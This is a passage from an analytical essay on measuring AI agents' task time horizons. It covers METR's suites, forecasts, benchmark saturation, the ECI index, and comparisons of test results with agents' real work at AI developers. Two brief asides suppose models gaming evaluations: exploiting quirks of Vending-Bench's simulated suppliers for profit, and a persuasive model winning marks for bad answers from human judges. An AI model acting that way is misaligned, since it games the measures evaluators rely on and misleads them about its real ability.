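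If so, an agent that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records. The measured horizon would rise sharply with little further gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people also benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could do far more planning and documentation than a human team would.

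Cotra also wonders whether the time horizon still makes sense at such lengths. A colleague has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. By that measure, a project that takes a year of one person's work but divides easily would be much shorter than a hard proof that one mathematician must work on for a year.

### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of a sharp acceleration in 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that large increases in reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite then in use. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than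 before but without very large jumps. Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of roughly eight hours half a year after GPT-5.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon. According to a commenter in tdko's LessWrong thread, the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the commenter correctly doubted that any model would reach eight times that within the year. Even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about an hour and a quarter after METR's noise correction. Another commenter noted that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best model had about 75%.

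In 2026 a forecast based on the long-run trend was too low. On 14 January, Cotra predicted what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours, and the historical rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

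Within weeks, that median looked too low because Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

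The November figure of about 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast but well short of 100 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would not reach 100 hours until spring 2027. The March revision seems to have overcorrected, unless a model without a published horizon is far ahead. It came just after one unusually high and imprecise result, which METR's later checks suggested was probably an overestimate.

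METR's original forecast has held up better, partly because it was broad. In 2025, METR extrapolated the trend to tasks that take people a month and got a date between 2027 and 2031. A working month is about 167 hours, or about two doublings from a 40-hour week. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, those doublings would take until the middle of 2027 at 3.6 months each, or until early 2028 at seven months each. Both dates are near the early end of METR's range.

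Errors in the human times should affect forecast dates less than they affect the horizons, since ErnestScribbler's corrections hardly changed the doubling time. The choice between a 3.6-month and a seven-month doubling time matters much more, because over three years the first multiplies horizons by about 1,000 and the second by about 35. That difference is tolerable in a forecast for mid-2027, but a forecast for 2030 depends almost entirely on which doubling time is used.

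### Horizons in other kinds of work

All these forecasts concern software and closely related tasks. When METR applied its method to other fields in July 2025, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and using a computer by sight equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If time horizons in both doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would trail software by about 19 to 24 months. If they doubled every seven months, it would trail by three to four years.

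METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could therefore have a week-long horizon in software and a horizon of minutes elsewhere. A week-long software horizon is also compatible with the much shorter horizons that Naam cites from inside OpenAI and Google.

Cybersecurity is among the fields with the longest horizons. UK AISI's higher estimate puts the leading models' 80% horizon at about 14 hours, many times METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. But the two organisations used different tasks and token budgets, so the gap does not show that models are that much better at hacking than at programming.

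The trend is least certain for work whose quality is hard to check. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Without automatic scoring, people must judge each attempt, and evaluators have few comparable results from older models with which to fit a trend.

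## Replacing tests that models have outgrown

METR's enlarged suite, TH1.1, could measure the leading models for only a few months. When METR published it on 29 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so few were long enough to test the model's limits.

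### How saturation appears in the data

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The passes set a lower limit on the horizon and the failures set an upper one. As the model fails fewer tasks, the upper limit becomes less precise before the lower one does. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate for five models on TH1.1.

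| Model | 50% horizon | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The interval is about equally wide in both directions for GPT-4 and o3, but for Opus 4.6 it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Opus 4.6 results still rule out a short horizon fairly well but hardly rule out a long one. This is a problem for safety evaluators, who mostly want evidence that a model cannot do something.

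A rough calculation shows how little five tasks can settle. Suppose METR had only those five and they were all the same length. A model that passes three has odds of success of 1.5 to 1, and a model that passes four has odds of 4 to 1. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the extra pass lengthens the horizon by

(ln 4 − ln 1.5) / 0.6 ≈ 1.6 doublings,

or a factor of about three. If the model passes all five, its horizon has no upper limit. The other 223 tasks steady the estimate, but they do so through the assumed shape of the curve, since they contain no direct evidence about tasks of that length.

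In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite was nearly saturated and that it was very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in that range. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

For the next six months, METR had no suite that could reliably measure the leading models. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it relied mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. (The original NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible.) METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. This evidence was enough to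 rank the model above Fable 5.1 but not to measure the gap between them, so METR could not add a point to the trend.

### Why longer tests arrive late

METR has introduced a new suite about every ten months: in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow in that time by a factor of

2^(10/3.6) ≈ 7.

To last until it is replaced, a suite therefore needs plenty of tasks about seven times as long as the leading model's horizon when the suite is released. In January 2026 that meant tasks of about 37 hours, close to the 40-hour limit in METR's guidelines for contributors and longer than any task in TH1.1. With a horizon of 40 hours, as in November, it means tasks of about 275 hours, or seven working weeks.

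Timing people on such tasks would be a large project. If four people attempted each of four 160-hour tasks, each equal to four working weeks, they would work for 2,560 hours in total, slightly more than all the human baselines behind METR's 2025 paper. At METR's advertised rate of $100 an hour, four attempts at one task would cost $64,000 before bonuses, and thirty tasks would cost $1.9 million. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics in 2024 were shocked that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000.

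Spending more money would not remove the delay. A baseliner needs the right skills, must not already know the project, and has to be free for a month. METR also bars baseliners from using language models, and programming for a month without one is increasingly unusual. Some attempts will fail, and an evaluator may learn only in the fourth week that the instructions were ambiguous, whereas the same fault in a one-hour task wastes only an hour.

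The model's own attempts are expensive too. One project in Epoch AI's MirrorCode can take a billion tokens. If every attempt used that many, METR's usual six attempts at each of thirty tasks would take 180 billion.

Evaluators must also score the results. Reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose saves work but can be very inaccurate. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which an AI judge reviewed the verdicts of automatic scoring programs. The judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from checks written by hand for the benchmark, and with 32.4% of those from tests inherited from the original code change. Many long tasks have no automatic check at all. If an expert needs one day to judge a month's worth of work, scoring six attempts at each of thirty tasks takes 180 working days for each model.

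### Time Horizon 2

METR avoided part of this cost in TH2 by estimating most of the human times. According to Faisal, METR acknowledges this reliance on estimates. Kinniment and colleagues published the TH2 results on 20 November 2026, in a report on public models' abilities relevant to the speed of AI research. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier suites, as well as more open-ended work.

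On tasks with checkable answers, the trend continued, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a week. The reliability of that figure depends on the estimates of how long the tasks take. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to errors that affect tasks of every length, but that finding would not apply to a suite in which the times for short tasks are measured and the times for long tasks are guesses that all err in the same direction.

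Suppose the estimates for week-long tasks are twice the true lengths and the times for shorter tasks are correct. A measured horizon of 40 hours would then really be 20 hours. Growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 0.7 doublings rather than the measured 1.7, so more than half of the apparent progress since February would be estimation error.

The direction of any such error is hard to guess. People planning a project tend to underestimate how long it will take, which would make the models' horizons too short. But abstractapplic suspected that METR's expert estimates for the hardest tasks in the first suite were too long. METR could learn a good deal by timing people on even five or six of the long tasks, chosen at random, and comparing the results with its earlier estimates.

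Kinniment and colleagues include appendices on how they estimated difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon. Diagnostics matter more in a suite with so many long tasks, where a flat stretch of the kind Nguyen and Fithian warned about could be mistaken for a jump in ability.

Another appendix describes the statistical model for a capability index (MCI). An index can rank models by which tasks they pass, even without a human completion time for every task, so bad estimates of how long people would take affect it less.

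### Tasks that need judgment

METR also added tasks that no program can grade. In one, the model designs an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff score the design. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

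METR's ratings show that models clearly improved at designing evaluations within a year. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being good enough to use, since METR's staff found no design that was. The ratings have no unit, so we can't use them to calculate a doubling time or to measure how far "borderline" is from a usable design.

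Both tasks also have a ceiling that longer tests lack. If evaluators mark a model by how well it agrees with human judges, a model that is better than the judges will lose marks whenever it correctly disagrees with them. Evaluators could reduce this problem by asking the judges to reconsider after reading the model's reasons, though a persuasive model might then win marks for bad answers.

TH2 has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. He thought much more research was needed to understand this more fully.

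The evaluation-design results also bear on whether models can write the tasks themselves, which would make suites cheaper to build. Claude wrote many of the SWAA tasks in METR's first suite, but those take people a few seconds, and a person can check one almost as quickly. Checking a month-long task is slow. The scoring program may accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and the model that wrote it may share the blind spots of the models being tested. As long as METR's staff find none of the designs useful, people still have to decide what the test should measure, though AI can save effort on other parts of the work, such as writing files or looking for loopholes.

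### Linking existing benchmarks

Epoch AI instead addresses saturation with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically links many benchmarks so that harder ones can take over where easier ones stop being useful. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that any one benchmark can compare models only during the short time when their scores are not close to 0% or 100%.

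The model behind the index resembles METR's curve:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the ability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR uses human time to set the difficulty of a task. Here the fitting procedure estimates *C*, *D* and α together from the scores alone.

If an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 0% on a hard one, and a new model scores 100% and 70%, neither benchmark can measure the capability gap between them. But if a third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, evaluators can estimate its gap from the old model on the easy benchmark and its gap from the new model on the hard one, then add the two. They can extend this method to newer models as long as they keep adding harder benchmarks and test enough models on both the old and new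 ones.

An index of this kind takes little work to produce, because other people have already built the benchmarks and often run them within days of a model's release. But it cannot measure abilities that its benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI would like to include more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics in its trend analysis.

The index is also not in hours. A forecaster can convert it by fitting a line to models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, then using that line to estimate the horizon of a model METR never measured. Naam examines one such conversion, which put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam objects that this figure is more than a hundred times the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

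The conversion looks high even compared with METR's tests. With METR's average slope, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 132 hours, or more than three working weeks, while TH2 gave roughly one week for recent models. The slope may be different on the new suite, and METR may not have tested the model that led in September, but a threefold gap is a good reason to distrust the line beyond the range of the models used to fit it. That range ends about where TH1.1 stopped being reliable, which is where forecasters would most like to use the conversion.

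### Software projects, businesses and open research problems

Very long software projects are the most direct extension of METR's tasks. In MirrorCode, an agent writes its own version of an existing program. A scoring program can check this version by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing the outputs, which allows weeks of work to be marked automatically. The original also gives the agent an exact specification, which few programmers get from a client, and if the program is well known, the agent may have seen its source code during training.

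SWE-Marathon has 20 project-scale software tasks that keep agents working for hours. Peng and colleagues report that across 1,300 runs, no combination of model and scaffold passed more than 30% on a single attempt. That left plenty of room for better models to score higher. In SlopCodeBench, another long benchmark, agents repeatedly extend their own code, and none completed any of the 36 problems. A test that every agent fails is no better at separating models than one that every agent passes, unless it also records partial progress. SlopCodeBench does record code quality, and the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs.

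SWE-Marathon also has only twenty tasks, so each counts for 5% of the score. It has no human completion times, so its results don't show whether a project that a model completes would take a person a week or a month.

A simulated business can test an agent without a list of tasks. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The score is the money it finishes with, so scoring is automatic. There is no maximum score, so the test does not saturate in the usual way, and evaluators can lengthen it by simulating more days. It tests whether an agent stays coherent over a very long run, though each decision is fairly simple. Profits do not convert into a time horizon, because earning twice as much does not mean completing a task twice as long. A model may also profit by exploiting an oddity of the simulated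 suppliers or customers.

Open-ended research problems, like those in RE-Bench, have no fixed maximum score. The NanoGPT speedrun shares this advantage, since each improvement beats a known record, but solutions behind public records can enter the training data. Comparisons with people depend on how long each side works. When METR first ran RE-Bench in 2024, agents did better than experts on short time budgets, while the experts gained more from additional hours. An evaluator who reported only one budget could have put either side ahead, depending on the budget chosen.

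### What short tasks already predict

All these tests tend to show that agents fail more often as the work gets longer. In July 2026, Peng and colleagues at Tencent argued that this alone is not evidence of a special weakness at long tasks, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes. Evaluators should therefore use an agent's measured skill at short tasks to calculate how often it would be expected to finish a long one, then compare that with how often it does.

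They divide a long task into stages that can each be checked, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the final tests. The agent attempts each stage from a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. If its chance of passing stage *i* is *qᵢ*, the expected success rate on the whole task is

*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*.

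The same agent, with the same tools and scaffold, then attempts the whole task from the beginning. The difference between the two results is the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(*P*(expected) / *P*(observed)).

An agent that makes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time has an expected success rate of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, on all four. If it does succeed 41% of the time, the residual is zero, and the longer task is harder only because it has more steps that can fail. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41, and something about doing the repairs in one run has made the agent about four times less likely to finish than expected. The residual can also be negative, for instance when an agent working straight through notices and corrects an earlier mistake.

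Evaluators have to do the calculation separately for each task. Suppose an agent passes every stage in half of a set of four-stage tasks, and passes each stage 60% of the time in the other half. Its average stage success rate is 80%, which suggests that it would complete 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the tasks. But it completes all of the first half and 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the second, so it completes about 56% overall. An evaluator who multiplied the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent did better on long tasks than its short-task skill predicted.

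METR's time horizon can mislead in the same way. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 80% on eight-hour tasks. If a 40-hour task were five independent eight-hour tasks, the model would succeed 33% of the time, yet by definition it completes 50% of 40-hour tasks. The model may be recovering from its mistakes, but a simpler explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as they did for GPT-5.

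Some evidence suggests that agents get worse as they go. ChainSWE consists of 304 software bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In the baseline setting, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs involved bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

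SWE-Milestone found an even larger gap. Agents scored around 80% or higher when they attempted software milestones separately, but the best score when they worked through them continuously was 38%. One agent fell from 93.2% to 21.1% on scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody has yet combined the separate scores into a prediction for the whole sequence, so ordinary compounding might account for part of the drop.

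Even a large residual does not identify its cause. The agent may have damaged the code, lost track of the goal or become distracted by a long record of its own work. Some runs in SWE-Marathon used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary when the record gets too long. None of these 71 runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have left out something essential, or compaction may have been most common in runs that were already going badly. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to compact the record in some runs and keep the full record in others, with everything else the same.

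The method is only a proposal so far. Peng and colleagues ran no experiments and found no earlier study that carried out every step. One difficulty is that the evaluator has to choose the starting points. A prepared checkpoint may reveal how the task divides into stages, and working that out is part of what makes the full task hard. An agent's own valid solution to one stage may also not fit the prepared start of the next. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints could even give residuals of opposite sign, in which case Peng and colleagues say the evaluator should report the range and draw no conclusion.

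It also takes many runs. Their approximate formula for the variance of the residual is

Σ (1 − *qᵢ*) / (*mᵢqᵢ*) + (1 − *P*) / (*m*₀*P*),

where *P* is the observed success rate on the whole task, *mᵢ* is the number of attempts at stage *i*, and *m*₀ is the number of full attempts. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, the variance is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. The 95% interval around 1.41 then runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent could be anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times less likely to finish than expected. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the full attempts, which are the expensive ones. With six attempts, METR's usual number, an agent with a 10% success rate has a 53% chance of never succeeding, and the residual cannot be calculated at all.

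Still, the comparison could eventually make long tests cheaper. If residuals are small and stable for a particular kind of work, evaluators could time people and test agents on week-long stages, then calculate the result for a two-month project that nobody had attempted in full. ChainSWE gives a reason not to do this yet, since its stage results would have overestimated what agents achieved when they had to keep working with their own code. A suite could include a few tasks that agents attempt both in stages and from start to finish, to measure how large a correction is needed and whether it shrinks as models improve.

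## Comparing test results with real work

METR's chart of time horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion holds only if a long horizon on METR's tasks predicts good performance in ordinary jobs, where the instructions may be vague and nobody has written a program to check the answer.

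### Messy tasks

In 2025 METR checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features of real work, which it calls messiness, and counted how many applied. For example, the agent might be able to make a mistake that it can't undo, the environment might change while it works, or it might have to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

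Among tasks of similar length, models succeeded less often at the messier ones, and each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. But success rates rose at similar speeds on messier and tidier tasks, and METR found no sign that progress on the messier ones had stalled. This is METR's main response to the criticism that its tasks are too tidy. The result covers only the range of messiness METR tested, which stops short of tasks like writing a research paper, and METR doubted whether such fast gains would carry over to realistic work.

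*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a newer test that puts agents in deliberately messy workspaces. The OpenClaw Foundation released it in November 2026. In each of its 100 everyday tasks, the agent gets a short request and a workspace of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. On average, even agents running the leading models did not fully complete 40% of the tasks.

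That is far more failures than METR's curve would predict. Suppose a typical ShellBench task takes a person half an hour. With METR's average slope of 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 98% of such tasks. The half hour is a guess, but even at four hours per task, the predicted pass rate would be 88%. Part of the gap may come from strict marking, since an agent that does most of a task still fails it.

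Agents can do better than expected from their horizons when the work is unusually tidy, as they did on the very precisely specified software projects that Cotra mentioned.

### Passing the tests and passing review

An automatic test may also accept work that an employer would send back. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR then read some of the code changes, failing any that had at least one of several kinds of fault, and found that none was ready to use. Many did what the task asked but had too few tests of their own, broke formatting rules or were poorly written.

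David Rein of METR cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the study was so small. A larger METR study (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, checked by people for fairness. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests on the model's code change. The first set should fail without a fix and pass with one, while the second should pass both times. Neither set checks whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

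METR asked four active maintainers from three of these projects whether they would merge 296 AI-written patches into the project's main code. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%.

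On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems. The maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%, or just over 30% after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24 percentage points and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's style, which was more common in GPT-5's patches than in the Claude models'. Strictness about style does not explain the whole gap, because METR found a similar gap when it counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

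METR does not interpret this as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. The review was also unrealistic in ways that could have helped or hurt the models. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped, but they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

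Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request (a proposed code change) check one particular solution, so they may fail a different but equally correct one. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

The evidence that review lowers the models' scores is much stronger than the evidence that it slows their progress. The share of patches that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slowdown. In METR's data, models also scored lower on messier tasks but improved at a similar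 rate.

A stricter standard can change a time horizon drastically. If reviewers reject half of a model's passing work at every task length, they can never accept more than half of its work, so the model has no 50% horizon, however well it does on tests. The human authors had 68% of their patches accepted, so by the same standard they would have no 80% horizon. To measure horizons by human review, evaluators would therefore have to let the agent revise its work, or compare its acceptance rate with people's instead of with 100%.

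### Delegated research at OpenAI

AI developers can avoid the question of whether test tasks are realistic by studying the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that its research organisation gave to agents from January to July. An AI agent classified the tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI counted only tasks whose actual outcomes it could determine. It also left points off its chart if they came from fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

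Success rates generally rose over the period, but agents still needed help. In the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention. Excluding assisted successes would therefore cut that group's success rate by more than half.

In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with estimates of how often agents succeeded without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

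| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what we would expect from METR's results. With METR's average slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks.

The results also differed by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the 25% figure as a weakness in core software engineering, which is probably too broad because this code is a specialised part of the field. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed instead criticised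 the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" they produced, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates don't contradict this, since the claim is about supervised work and doesn't include a success rate. But someone who gave the agent a full day's work in October and left it unsupervised should have expected it to fail more than half the time.

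### Estimated hours and changing requests

The task lengths in OpenAI's reports are estimates. If the estimates are noisy, some shorter tasks end up in the four-to-eight-hour group and some longer ones in the two-to-four-hour group, so the two groups' success rates look more alike than they would with accurate estimates.

Estimates of how long tasks take can also be wrong by different amounts for short and long tasks. When METR calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, it used programmers' estimates of how long each problem would take. These estimates were too low by a larger factor for the easiest problems than for the rest. This probably made weaker models' horizons look too short and overall progress look too fast. If OpenAI's estimates have a similar fault, its trend could also overstate progress.

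A change in what people delegate can shift the success rate even if the models stay the same. Suppose researchers make equal numbers of requests for monitoring training runs and for writing inference code. At the rates above, agents would succeed at 52% of the requests. If the researchers learned from experience and made four monitoring requests for every coding request, the success rate would rise to 68%.

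Success rates in real work can understate how much agents have improved, because people trust better agents with harder work. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

NeuronFeed reports that by May 2026 a quarter of individual users outside OpenAI had asked the company's Codex agents for work that would take a person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December 2025. These figures count requests, whether or not the agent succeeded.

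OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure the improvement in the models alone. OpenAI could largely separate the two effects by saving a random sample of the requests from March, along with the code and data as they were then, and giving them to the October models.

The two groups of tasks are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizon. Treat every task in a group as having the same length, the geometric middle of the range, which is 2.83 hours for the shorter group and 5.66 for the longer. For October, the logarithms of the odds of success are

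ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16 and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62.

The lengths differ by one doubling, so the slope β is 0.46. The 50% horizon is then

2.83 / 2^(0.16 / 0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours.

The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes, so OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's tests. That difference in growth is modest, given how rough the estimate is and how much the requests may have changed. The horizons themselves differ much more, with METR's figure of about 40 hours being about 18 times OpenAI's later internal figure.

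OpenAI is also an unusually favourable workplace for agents. Its staff know the tools well, pay little or nothing for extra use, and often work on systems close to the ones they are building. Agents would probably do worse at a typical company.

### Other trials of real work

Google DeepMind published comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. According to ratios that Naam calculated, the data imply an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes on work inside Google. The same ratios give about 12 minutes for OpenAI. Because the two results are so close, it is less likely that either reflects something peculiar to one company's staff or code.

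Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

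Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable. Anthropic could count an agent as having led a four-hour task even if a person corrected the agent twice, but OpenAI would not count that task as an unassisted success. OpenAI's percentage is also a share of the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development work, including work nobody would think of giving to an agent.

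Epoch AI set a higher bar in the November 2026 trial that Hong described, and none of the six models met its standard for an employee. This trial tests whether AI can replace workers much more directly than ShellBench or SWE-bench does, because an employer needs somebody who does the whole job acceptably, not only the parts that suit them. Its result is also the hardest to compare with a time horizon. A model could complete most week-long programming tasks and still fall short as a colleague, and one organisation's standard is weak evidence of what others would accept.

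### Naam's critique

Naam makes the strongest public case that time horizons mislead people about real work. Naam mainly criticizes forecasts that extrapolate from METR's chart, not METR's measurements. One forecast, converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

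Naam attributes the gap partly to how evaluators choose tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so it tends to leave out the messier parts of a job, even in software. Naam credits METR with understanding this problem and trying to fix it, and Kinniment and colleagues included a few judgment tasks in TH2.

#### The conversion from ECI

Naam addresses several objections, including that ECI may not be the right measure. The 26.7 hours are indeed about three times as long as METR's own tests imply. A 50% horizon of about 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. That is 40 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, instead of 133 times. The conversion therefore explains much of the gap, but the rest is very large.

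#### Differences between developers

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. The 26.7-hour figure is for the leading model on the index, whichever company made it, while the internal data come from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic's models are much better at real work, the comparison makes the forecast look worse than it is.

Naam also compared the companies' horizons with converted ECI scores for the models they actually used. This reduced the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, about a quarter of the original figures. These ratios are fairer to quote, although they still depend on the conversion from ECI. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing similarly detailed data, without which nobody outside the company can check whether its internal horizon is longer.

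#### Impossible tasks

Some tasks that people delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to reach a speed the hardware can't deliver. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suites, but a company's records include whatever its staff requested. If a fifth of the requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to zero for everyone.

The next table shows how much this could matter. It repeats the rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks, but leaves out a fixed share of the requests in each group on the assumption that they were impossible.

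| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 3 h 1 min | 15 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 19 min | 44 min |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 25 min | 1 h 17 min |

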